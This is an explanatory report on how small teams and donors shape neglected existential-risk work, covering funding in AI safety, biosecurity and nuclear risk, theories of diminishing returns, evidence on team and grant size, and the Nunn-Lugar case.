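# How small research groups and donors influence neglected existential-risk work

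## Who are the small groups and donors, and how large is the field around them?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pathogen that killed everyone would be an example of the first, and a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow is the usual example of the second. Governments spend heavily on related subjects, such as arsenals, hospitals and computer science, but much less on the outcomes that would end or cripple civilisation. For long stretches, a few university groups, small charities and private donors did much of the thinking about those outcomes. How much difference they made is disputed. Other people would have done some of their work a little later, but some of it might never have been done.

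Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that includes any risk of harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity would recover. A nuclear war that starved two billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Many grant programmes use the broader term, which is one reason it is hard to say how much money goes to existential risk alone.

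Most arguments about small donors depend on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person, team or grant. If a donor pays $50,000 for a study that another fund would have paid for three months later, the donor's counterfactual impact is getting the study three months earlier, plus whatever the other fund bought with the money it saved. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the donor, so every figure for counterfactual impact is partly a guess.

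Field-building means training the people and creating the institutions, journals, courses and funding that let a subject sustain itself. For example, a donor who pays for a summer course on pandemic prevention, and then for its graduates' first jobs, is building a field. An epistemic community is a network of experts with shared beliefs and methods whom policymakers turn to for knowledge, as American officials turned to arms-control scholars during the Cold War.

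### What counts as small

In this report, a small team is an organisation or working group of fewer than about 50 people. A small donor is a person or fund giving less than about $1 million a year to this work. A mid-sized funder gives about $1 million to $50 million a year, and a large funder gives more than that. These cutoffs are conventions and don't mark sharp differences between organisations. A small team can also be a large funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants mostly to reduce extinction risk from AI, has a staff of ten, and its giving rose from $35 million in 2025 to about $64 million in 2026.

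Small donors often pool their money and let somebody else choose the grants. According to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises very rich donors, is now closing that fund. Other donors give more and are more involved in choosing grants. Two individuals put roughly $100,000 and $200,000 into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new joint grantmaking scheme, alongside donors giving millions.

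### Four routes to influence

A small group cannot pass a law or run a vaccine factory, so it has to influence what other people think, know or fund. It can do this in roughly four ways, and may use several.

A small group can find or frame a problem. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, recalls that non-governmental organisations were demanding deep cuts in nuclear forces before Ronald Reagan voiced the goal and found a partner in Mikhail Gorbachev. That sequence doesn't show that the organisations caused Reagan to adopt the goal, and Krepon was writing to urge foundations to give. Still, a president can more easily adopt a goal that already has advocates and worked-out arguments.

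BlueDot Impact began in 2022 as a training organisation for AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from AI systems. By 1 November 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it had also made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and 1,181 quick grants averaging about $3,000. Grants of these sizes pay for a few months of someone's time, and rarely for a finished piece of research. Their value depends on whether that person stays in the field.

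A small group can supply evidence or a draft when officials must make a decision. By Krepon's account, as the Soviet Union dissolved, there was no plan for its "loose nukes", the weapons at risk of slipping out of state control, until specialists at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, conceived one. The specialists were few, but two large donors, the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, had supported the wider community for years. That long support mattered because officials who need a plan within weeks can only turn to people who have already spent years on the subject.

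A small funder can also pay for work that others will not. Manifund, an open funding platform, practises regranting, which means giving chosen individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgement. In August 2023, four people provided $143,000 through Manifund to start Timaeus, an AI-safety research group. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents Timaeus as proof that regranting works, because the group grew and later merged with Resolution, a new organisation that won a $160 million grant. However, Manifund chose this example for a fundraising appeal, and the appeal does not rule out that another funder would have started Timaeus the same autumn.

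Counting unfunded projects gives better evidence of a gap. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a platform meant to make AI safety grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a range its founders thought big funders could not serve. The platform's first $1 million drew 581 applications and funded 33 projects. Manifund records that reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round, though some may have found money elsewhere.

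Large institutions also have big budgets, legal authority, laboratories and permanence. The MacArthur Foundation paid out $561.6 million in 2025, and the $76.7 million it spent on administration was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire main round of 2026. Only a government can ratify a treaty or shut a dangerous laboratory. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which no small donor could match.

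Size also affects what grantees can do with each dollar. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, argues that large, multi-year commitments leave room for innovative approaches, while small, ad hoc and restricted grants do not. Small funds can also close. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants to individual AI-safety researchers, closed in August 2026 after nine years. Large foundations are more permanent, but they also stop funding work on particular risks.

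### The money in AI safety

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a leading charity in a movement that tries to direct giving by evidence, estimated that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours counted about $40 million from donors in that movement for 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. These estimates define the field differently, but the later growth is far too large for those differences to explain. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 39 times the estimated spending of the whole field in 2017.

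The figures below come from Manifund, which is itself on the list and warns that many are best guesses from public information. An (e) marks an estimate, target or forecast, and an (o) marks a figure that covers other causes too.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Size of grants | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M (o) | $1B (e) | $12,000 to $160M | 75 (e) |
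| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (e, o) | not published | 3 publicly named |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M (e) | not published | 18 (e) |
| Macroscopic | $30M | up to $100M (e, o) | $100,000 to $15M | 11 (e) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M (o) | $64M (e, o) | about $550,000 on average in 2026 | 10, plus 12 part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet running | $45M (e) | not published | 2, plus 15 part-time evaluators |
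| Manifund | $6M | $8M (e) | up to $500,000 | 2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M (e) | usually $10,000 to $150,000 | 1 |

Several of these figures have caveats. Coefficient's $409 million combines two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general, so it exceeds the $351 million Coefficient itself reports. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that is no longer online. The $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is the maximum for all its giving, which also includes animal welfare and work on democracy.

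The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. The Foundation is the non-profit that controls the AI company OpenAI, and its stake in the company makes it the richest charity in the United States, with about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its main grants in 2025 were $40.5 million for 208 community organisations. The Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* (June 2026) announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. The Foundation had published no list of those grants by 1 November. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) describes a larger promise of at least $1 billion over a year, which also covers disease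 research and jobs.

Including five more funders that Manifund tracks, the expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Both totals include some double counting, because funders give through one another, and two of the thirteen funders have no figure for 2025. Both also leave out most of what AI companies and governments spend on safety. Still, a $1 million gift, which equalled a ninth of the field's spending in 2017, is only about one part in 1,850 of the total expected for 2026.

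The table also lists more funders than there are independent sources of money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports just over $200 million from other donors that year, across all causes, out of a total of more than $1 billion. Moskovitz also gave $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the remaining $34 million. Both men backed the first round of Lightcone Commons. A researcher turned down by three of these funders may have been seeking money from only two fortunes, though different people judged the applications.

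Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, says its main constraint is staff time. A billion dollars spread over 75 staff is about $13 million each. Coefficient has become quick at making large grants, and approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation, but a $20,000 grant still takes someone an afternoon. In September 2026 it handed its career-transition grants to BlueDot, along with a grant to support the programme. BlueDot now chooses the recipients, but some of the money is still Coefficient's, so a small grantmaker's record can include grants that a large funder helped pay for.

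### Nuclear and biological risk

Nuclear philanthropy has moved in the opposite direction. The forecasting page *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* reproduces yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of foundation grants: $45.9 million in 2016, $83.7 million in 2018, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Part of the swing reflects one donor, the MacArthur Foundation, whose *Nuclear Challenges* records $100 million between 2015 and 2020 and a final $30 million for 2021 to 2023. If MacArthur spread that $30 million evenly, it supplied more than a third of the 2021 total.

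Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported that in 2025 Carnegie, Longview and two other funders pledged $10.2 million in new money over two years, in grants of probably at least $500,000. That allows for about twenty grants at most, and the minimum is too high for many lone researchers. A donor with $1 million could have supplied nearly 4 percent of all nuclear philanthropy in 2021, a share that nobody with $1 million can now approach in AI safety. But philanthropy is a small part of all spending on nuclear risk. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, estimated nuclear philanthropy at about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020, while one rough guess at total spending, including by governments, is about $4 billion.

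The size of the field around biological risk depends almost entirely on what counts as biosecurity. If influenza and drug-resistant infections are included, foundations give roughly $1 billion a year, though that estimate could be off by a factor of two or three. Governments may spend up to $100 billion a year, including $24.3 billion by the United States in 2023. Most of this money pays for vaccines, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens cause illness. Only around 4 percent of the foundation money, perhaps $40 million a year, went to the areas most relevant to the worst pandemics. Coefficient Giving has since raised its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Before that increase, foundations outside the effective altruism movement had given very little for better protective masks or for far-ultraviolet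 lamps that kill germs in indoor air.

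## Why might a small team or sum achieve more in a neglected area?

A gift of $1 million to AI safety was a far larger share of the field's funding in 2017 than it is in 2026. Most people who give to neglected causes believe that the earlier million did far more good. They reason that people do the cheapest and most promising work first, so early donors get to fund it. This is often right, but it assumes that each additional dollar achieves less than the one before, which isn't true of some neglected fields.

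### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors in the effective altruism movement often compare problems on three factors. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance neglectedness tractability* explains importance as how much better the world would be without the problem, and tractability as how solvable the problem is. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to it, relative to its size. Many people use the three as a checklist. 80,000 Hours turned them into an equation:

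good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first fraction is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. An extra $1 million is a 10 percent increase for a field that has $10 million, and a 0.2 percent increase for a field that has $500 million. The middle terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition and cannot show by itself that neglected problems are a better use of money. That conclusion also depends on an assumption about tractability, that a 1 percent increase in resources solves about as much of the problem in a large field as in a small one. Very few people try to put numbers into the equation, according to the essay *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*.

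### Logarithmic returns

That assumption means that results grow with the logarithm of funding. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for any field with many dissimilar problems, using "law" loosely, as in Moore's law. Under this law, the value of a field's work is k·ln(F), where F is the field's funding and k represents how much is at stake and how readily effort produces results. The next dollar is then worth k/F. Each doubling of funding adds the same value, 0.69k, whether the field goes from $10 million to $20 million or from $500 million to $1 billion.

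Suppose a donor can give $1 million to one of two fields. The gift produces k·ln(11/10), or 0.095k, in a field with $10 million. It produces k·ln(501/500), or 0.002k, in a field with $500 million, which is about 48 times less. This is slightly below the 50-fold difference in the fields' funding because the gift itself makes the small field less neglected.

Returns would follow this curve if a field's opportunities differed enormously in cost but much less in benefit. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a household that can buy clean drinking water or a mansion, and sensibly buys the water first. A field might have as many useful projects costing between $10,000 and $100,000 as between $100,000 and $1 million, all of about equal value. If funders take the cheap ones first, each further batch costs roughly ten times as much as the one before.

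The evidence for the logarithmic curve comes mostly from old fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns imply. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt grants that it may have other causes. He also expects the curve to fit poorly at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near its end, where they may be lower. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. A square-root curve flattens more slowly, so if both fields in the example followed the same one, the $1 million would do about 7 times as much in the small field,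 instead of 48 times.

Somebody else may also do the same work later. Suppose F is all the money a field has ever received, and the $10 million field will receive another $490 million whatever the donor does. The gift then raises the final total from $500 million to $501 million, and the lasting gain is only 0.002k, the same as a late donor's. The early donor has mainly made the work happen sooner. In medicine, that saves people who would have died while waiting. Against an existential risk, it matters a great deal if the danger may arrive before the field matures, but much less if there is plenty of time. The formula also leaves out any later money that the early gift attracts.

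The answer also depends on how narrowly the donor defines the field, since almost any cause looks neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. In nuclear risk, an extra $1 million is worth 0.021k if the donor counts only the $47 million a year from foundations, but 0.00025k if the donor also counts government spending, a difference of more than 80 times. Leaving out government spending is right only if governments don't fund the kind of work the donor has in mind.

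### What can cancel the advantage

The comparison of the two fields assumed that k was the same in both. The small field's advantage disappears if its k is 48 times smaller. A difference that large is plausible, because one hazard can easily be hundreds of times less likely than another to cause extinction. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* gives this as one reason why diminishing returns do not guarantee that more funding does more good in a neglected field. Returns may diminish within each of two fields while every dollar still does more good in the larger one.

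Donors can also fool themselves about k by counting one fact several times. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* describes how a problem that scores well on neglectedness also scores well on importance, because nobody has dealt with it and it remains serious, and on tractability, because nobody has tried the most promising approaches. Nearly all of the case then rests on the fact that few people work on the problem.

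Start-up costs are another reason a small sum may achieve less in a neglected area. Suppose that useful work cannot begin until $20 million has been spent on a laboratory. A gift of $1 million to a field with $10 million achieves nothing unless other donors supply the remaining $9 million, whereas the last $1 million completes the laboratory. Returns therefore rise before they fall, and the best time to give is in the middle. *Against neglectedness* makes this objection about causes where little good comes until all the parts are brought together at the end. A mission to deflect an asteroid is one example, because an unfinished spacecraft is of no use.

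The objection about start-up costs is weaker when nobody knows how much a problem will cost to solve. Cotton-Barratt argued separately that the expected benefit of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty also grows roughly with the logarithm of the money spent. If a problem is as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, the chance that the next dollar solves it is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so a dollar again does more in a field that has received little money. Start-up costs therefore count most heavily against small donors when the cost is known and high, as with a telescope or a vaccine trial, and less when the missing piece is an idea.

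A problem may also be neglected because nobody can solve it. Hardly anyone funds defences against a nearby exploding star, partly because such an event is so unlikely and partly because nobody knows how to stop one. Other funders may have looked at a subject, found nothing worth paying for and moved on without publishing their reasons. Other causes of neglect are less discouraging. The subject may be new, or most of the benefit may go to people who are not yet born and so cannot vote or pay. A donor needs to know which reason applies, and *Against neglectedness* rightly argues that even a shallow look at the problem is better evidence than neglect alone.

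A small sum may have its clearest advantage in funding early studies, since a $50,000 study can show whether a $5 million programme has any chance of working. The study is worth paying for even if the answer is no, because it spares the next donor an expensive mistake. It is worth most where nobody has looked before, because in a crowded field another $50,000 study usually confirms what people already suspect.

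### Hits-based giving

Another argument for small, speculative grants is that success is unevenly distributed. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, wrote that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was open to supporting work with a more than 90 percent chance of failing. If a few projects account for most of the good from giving, a funder's record depends on whether it backed one of them, and its failures hardly matter. Venture capitalists reason the same way about start-ups.

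A $50,000 grant with a 5 percent chance of producing something worth $5 million has an expected value of $250,000, five times its cost, even though 19 in 20 such grants produce nothing. Good opportunities of this kind are more likely to remain in a neglected area, because in a crowded field somebody has probably already funded the obvious ones.

The 5 percent and the $5 million are guesses, and funders can correct them only very slowly from experience. A funder whose grants each have a 5 percent chance of success has a 36 percent chance of making twenty grants without a hit. For a funder whose grants each have a 1 percent chance, the figure is 82 percent. Twenty failures in a row therefore do little to distinguish the two funders, and a single success may be luck. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to measure the real rate and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry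 it out.

The strategy also suits a large funder better than a small one. If each grant has a 5 percent chance of success, a donor who makes ten grants has a 40 percent chance of at least one hit, while a funder that makes a hundred has a more than 99 percent chance. In a talk recorded by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky pointed out that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz could spend decades learning the subject, hire their own staff and create new organisations, which smaller donors might not be able to do. Small donors can make enough grants by pooling their money in a fund, but they still need somebody who can choose well, or at least evidence that choosing matters less than spreading the money around.

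### Are small teams more original?

Science has millions of teams and a public record of their work, so it is the obvious place to test whether being small helps a team. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) is the best-known test. It analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, and for papers it measured team size by the number of authors.

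Their measure, the disruption index, depends on what later papers cite. Let A be the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of the works in its reference list. Let B be the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those works, and C the number that cite the older works but ignore the paper. The index is

D = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

The disruption score, D, runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite a study but none of its references, 20 cite both and 120 cite only the references, D is 0.2. A high score is supposed to mean that a study replaced what came before, and a negative score that it built on earlier work. The 1987 paper that launched research on self-organised criticality scores 0.86. A 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, for which Wolfgang Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize, scores −0.58, because papers that cite it nearly always cite its predecessors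 too.

Wu and colleagues found that 8.6 percent of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5 percent of all papers, compared with 1.4 percent of papers by teams of ten. As teams grew from one member to fifty, their papers fell by 70 percentiles in measured disruption. Wu and colleagues also found this pattern when they compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, so it did not arise only because original people prefer to work alone.

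Two less famous results from Wu and colleagues should interest donors more than their main finding that small teams are more disruptive. First, engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions to that finding, and most technical work on AI safety is computer science. Wu and colleagues suspected that their data caused the exceptions, because these disciplines publish mainly at conferences and the database covered only journals. Second, among about 478,000 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This might be because reviewers are cautious, because applicants write what they expect cautious reviewers to like, or because grantees have to deliver what they proposed. A private donor with a two-page application form may avoid some of these problems, but the study did not test private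 grants.

Critics soon attacked the index. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) pointed out that reference lists have grown. Articles in *Nature* averaged 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which increases C and moves the score towards zero. Teams grew over the same decades, so a comparison of small and large teams is partly a comparison of old and new papers. Petersen and colleagues also objected to the use of percentiles. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change in D can move a paper past millions of others. In their analysis of 7.8 million articles, the effect of team size was very small, and it turned positive from eight coauthors upwards.

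*Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), by Lin, Li and Wu, argues that counting only citations from a paper's first five years, as an earlier analysis did, hides the influence of small teams, whose work tends to catch on late.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the matter by running every reasonable version of the analysis on the same data, about 108,000 papers published between 2000 and 2005, mostly in natural science and medicine. Small teams had a statistically significant advantage in 69 percent of the 320 versions. They then dropped the versions they thought badly designed, such as those that used a five-year window or did not compare papers by the same author. Of the remaining 60 versions, 58 favoured small teams and none significantly favoured large ones.

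But the advantage was very small. On average, going from two authors to seven lowered the disruption score by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much papers' scores vary. The gap between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth was six times as large, at 30 percent of a standard deviation. If those figures are roughly right, a donor should care far more about who is in a team than how many people are in it. *Small teams disrupt?* (2026) describes a preprint in which Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou, using data on more than 14 million papers, argue that the way a team collaborates matters more than its size.

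Huang and Xie (2026) reopened the dispute in October with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, an analysis of about 47 million publications. They attributed most of the small-team advantage to larger teams citing more works. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, large teams had the advantage. They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. It ranks a Nobel-winning paper above an ordinary one 98 percent of the time, against 73 percent for the old index. On this index, average disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

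Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu had led the original study. Their main objection is that the new index gives a highly cited paper a positive score almost regardless of what the paper did. A paper with 1,000 citations cannot score negative against any reference with fewer than 500, because a negative score requires more than half of the papers citing the paper to cite that reference too. Most references in a typical list have few citations, so the average comes out positive. In their data, the Bose–Einstein paper scores −0.55 on the old index and 0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 become positive on the new one.

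This objection is serious because an index that labels nearly every important paper disruptive will be very good at picking out Nobel winners but very bad at distinguishing the two kinds of advance. Yet the reply does not fully restore the original claim. Lin and colleagues show that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams of several authors more often produce work that strongly builds on its predecessors, but not that small teams more often produce work that overturns them. On present evidence, a small team is about as likely as a large one to do original science, so small size alone is not a good reason to fund a team.

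### Grant size and the value of spreading money

For a donor with a fixed budget, studies of grant size are more useful than author counts, which don't show what a paper cost. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution, all with grants from Canada's natural sciences council. They assumed that a researcher's impact is proportional to funding raised to some power b. If b is below 1, doubling a researcher's funding less than doubles their impact, so many small grants have more total impact than a few big ones.

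For the number of papers, b was about 0.4 in animal biology and ecology, so a researcher with twice the money published about a third more. In chemistry, b was 0.84. For citations, b was closer to 1, and in chemistry it was slightly above 1, though that difference could be due to chance. Funding explained at most 28 percent of the differences between researchers on any measure.

The study also compared researchers' best papers, which matter most to hits-based giving. On average, the best paper of a researcher with double funding drew 58 percent more citations than the best paper of one researcher with an average grant. But the double grant could have paid for two researchers, and researchers with the same funding differ so much that the better of two is usually quite good. The well-funded researcher's best paper drew 14 percent fewer citations than the best paper from a random pair with average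 grants. Two smaller grants also yielded 20 percent more highly cited articles than one large grant.

That result supports spreading money when nobody can predict which researchers will do best, and Fortin and Currie found little evidence that the council could. Researchers whose grants it increased did not publish more afterwards. A researcher's earlier impact did predict later impact, so past work can help funders choose. But in a neglected field, few applicants have any past work on the subject.

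In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) studied a much larger group, 12,720 researchers in Québec, and grants worth $8.1 billion. In health and social science, about a fifth of the researchers shared 80 percent of the money. Mongeon and colleagues estimated the same kind of power relation and concluded that concentrating funds generally brings diminishing returns. The table converts some of their estimates into the extra output associated with doubling the funding. An entry of 100 percent would mean constant returns.

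| Field and measure | All researchers | Without statistical outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Health, articles | 19% | 32% |
| Health, top-cited articles | 18% | 56% |
| Natural science and engineering, articles | 25% | 90% |
| Natural science and engineering, top-cited articles | 18% | 133% |
| Social science, articles | 14% | 56% |
| Social science, top-cited articles | 6% | 30% |

The results in the second column give less support to small grants. In natural science and engineering, removing 60 of 3,142 researchers changed sharply diminishing returns to nearly constant returns for articles and to increasing returns for top-cited articles. An estimate that changes this much when 2 percent of the sample is removed is not a firm basis for policy. The other fields show diminishing returns with or without the removals.

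Older studies mostly find that research output grows more slowly than funding. One study of 720 American bioscientists, cited by Mongeon and colleagues, found that a 10 percent larger budget brought 7.5 percent more articles. At the American National Institutes of Health, productivity levelled off at grants above about $700,000 a year, a sum few small funders could pay. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen reviewed this literature in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2019), and warned in Research Professional News that the results are not clear-cut and that many of the studies have conceptual flaws. Because councils choose whom to fund, nobody has compared similar researchers who were randomly assigned large and small grants.

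### Applying this to existential risk

The Canadian professors already had salaries and university laboratories, so their grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork. In a neglected field, a grant often has to cover the researcher's salary, and sometimes the rent. Fortin and Currie saw hints that funding below roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year made no difference to impact, though they had too few researchers to be sure. The equivalent threshold must be much higher for someone without a university post. Their results therefore support splitting a $200,000 grant into two of $100,000 more than they support splitting it into twenty of $10,000.

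Citations are also a poor measure of how much research reduces risk, because a report with no citations may persuade six officials to change a safety rule, while a widely cited paper may change nothing outside universities. Some dangers call for one success that everybody can copy, such as a technique for making AI systems safer, so a single small team may be enough. Reducing other dangers depends on many people's combined efforts, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and a small team's share will always be small.

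Some research needs expensive equipment or more people than a small group has. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that science often advances through large telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers, and that small groups often have too few researchers to build on one another's ideas. Work on several existential risks faces similar limits. A few people can design a better test for a pathogen, but they need a high-containment laboratory to handle the most dangerous pathogens safely, and a clinical trial needs hundreds or thousands of volunteers. Training the largest AI models takes computing power that only a few companies and governments can afford.

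Small teams can make discoveries with equipment that somebody else has paid for, such as a telescope they could never have built. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) accepts Wu and colleagues' account of small teams and concludes that astronomers should protect access to observing time, because it helps small groups the way an incubator helps start-ups. In AI safety, the equivalent is access to computing and to the models themselves. A few researchers can use rented computers to study the inner workings of a model whose developer has published it, and a grant of $50,000 may cover the cost. To study how the largest unpublished models behave during training, they need a company to give them access, which a small donor's money cannot buy.

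## How did small groups change policy on nuclear weapons and asteroids?

Small groups of academics and scientists influenced American and Soviet nuclear policy at the end of the Cold War, and a few dozen astronomers got the United States to search for dangerous asteroids. Governments paid for nearly all of the work that followed.

### Securing the Soviet arsenal

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow briefly overthrew Mikhail Gorbachev, whose country had about 27,000 nuclear weapons. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev shortly afterwards and came home convinced that the United States had to help the Soviet Union keep control of its weapons. His counterpart in the House, Les Aspin, had separately proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid. They merged their plans into one amendment. It would have used defence money to provide food aid, dismantle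 weapons, convert arms factories and house retired missile officers. The White House gave little support, and many members of Congress saw the plan as foreign aid to an old enemy. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, finished a study with several colleagues called *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. It came from a task force that the Carnegie Corporation funded through grants to Brookings. Most experts had worried about accidental war or a surprise attack, but Carter's team asked who would control the weapons if the Soviet Union fell apart. In a 2016 speech, published by the Defense Department as *Remarks at the 25th Anniversary of the Cooperative Threat Reduction*, Carter explained that command and control was a human system as well as a technical one, so it could break down along with the society around it. The study recommended an American programme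 to help any successor states secure the weapons.

On 19 November David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought Carter and two other experts, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of Brookings, to meet Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. Carter stayed afterwards to draft a bill with three Senate aides. Two days later he repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast, using an analysis that an assistant had flown down from Harvard the night before. The Senate passed the Nunn-Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, only 12 days after the earlier plan had failed. It authorised $500 million from the Pentagon's budget. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December, and the Soviet Union dissolved later that month.

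By December 2009, according to Lugar's figures, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers and 32 nuclear submarines. Gloria Duffy, who had helped to run the programme at the Pentagon, wrote for the Commonwealth Club in 2016 that it had eliminated or helped to eliminate more than 11,000 warheads, at a cost to the United States of more than $15 billion. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

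### What the foundations bought

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a study of how much of this change was caused by philanthropy. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, pointed out that the failed amendment serves as a kind of control, because Congress rejected that plan but accepted a similar one after senators heard Carter's briefing. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly.

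It is an imperfect control, because other things changed in those 12 days. Lugar's support made the plan bipartisan, and he and Nunn narrowed it to the weapons, which made it look less like charity. Four Soviet visitors had also come to Washington between late October and 15 November to ask for help. One of them, the deputy atomic energy minister Viktor Mikhailov, told a group of senators that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its warheads. An American arms-control expert later said nothing would have happened without the Russians, and Lugar gave their warnings much of the credit. But Mikhailov made his appeal about three weeks before Nunn and Aspin gave up, so it cannot have been enough by itself.

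Nunn had worried about Soviet weapons for years, and his staff and Lugar's were already working on a similar scheme when they met Carter, so the study didn't give Nunn the idea either. A former member of Carter's team recalled that Carter had not gone to the meeting to sell any particular programme. He had a detailed account of what could go wrong and a list of things to do about it, which was useful to the two senators because they had only a few days left before Congress adjourned for the year.

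Soskis concluded that Nunn might well have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. That seems right, so philanthropy probably sped up the law by months. Those months may have been valuable because the Soviet state was collapsing, but less so if the Pentagon was slow to use its new powers. In the 1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the programme had so far done relatively little. A law passed in the spring of 1992 might have led to the first dismantled missile at nearly the same date. It would be a mistake to credit the foundations with all the warheads, or to measure their leverage by dividing $15 billion by the cost of Carter's study.

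The study was only the last and cheapest part of what the foundations funded. The Carnegie Corporation (2005) reports that it put $50 million into a programme on avoiding nuclear war from 1983 to 1990, about half of it for work related to the Soviet Union. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation, which has since left the nuclear field, gave Brookings $5 million over five years. Both foundations were large, although Carnegie's average of about $6 million a year makes it a mid-sized funder of this work. The team of experts they supported was small. Carter and Perry already knew Nunn and Lugar from years of Carnegie meetings, and a new donor with $100,000 could not have created that relationship in October 1991.

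*Politics and the Bomb*, by the political scientist Sara Kutchesfahani, treats the experts as an epistemic community, and her earlier dissertation divides their influence into four stages. American and Soviet specialists first worked out the policy, then spread it through regular meetings. Next, politicians adopted it, with Hamburg linking the experts to the senators. Finally, the policy had to persist after the law passed. The experts had an unusual advantage at this stage because two of them went on to run it. Perry became deputy secretary and then secretary of defence, and Carter took charge of the programme as an assistant secretary.

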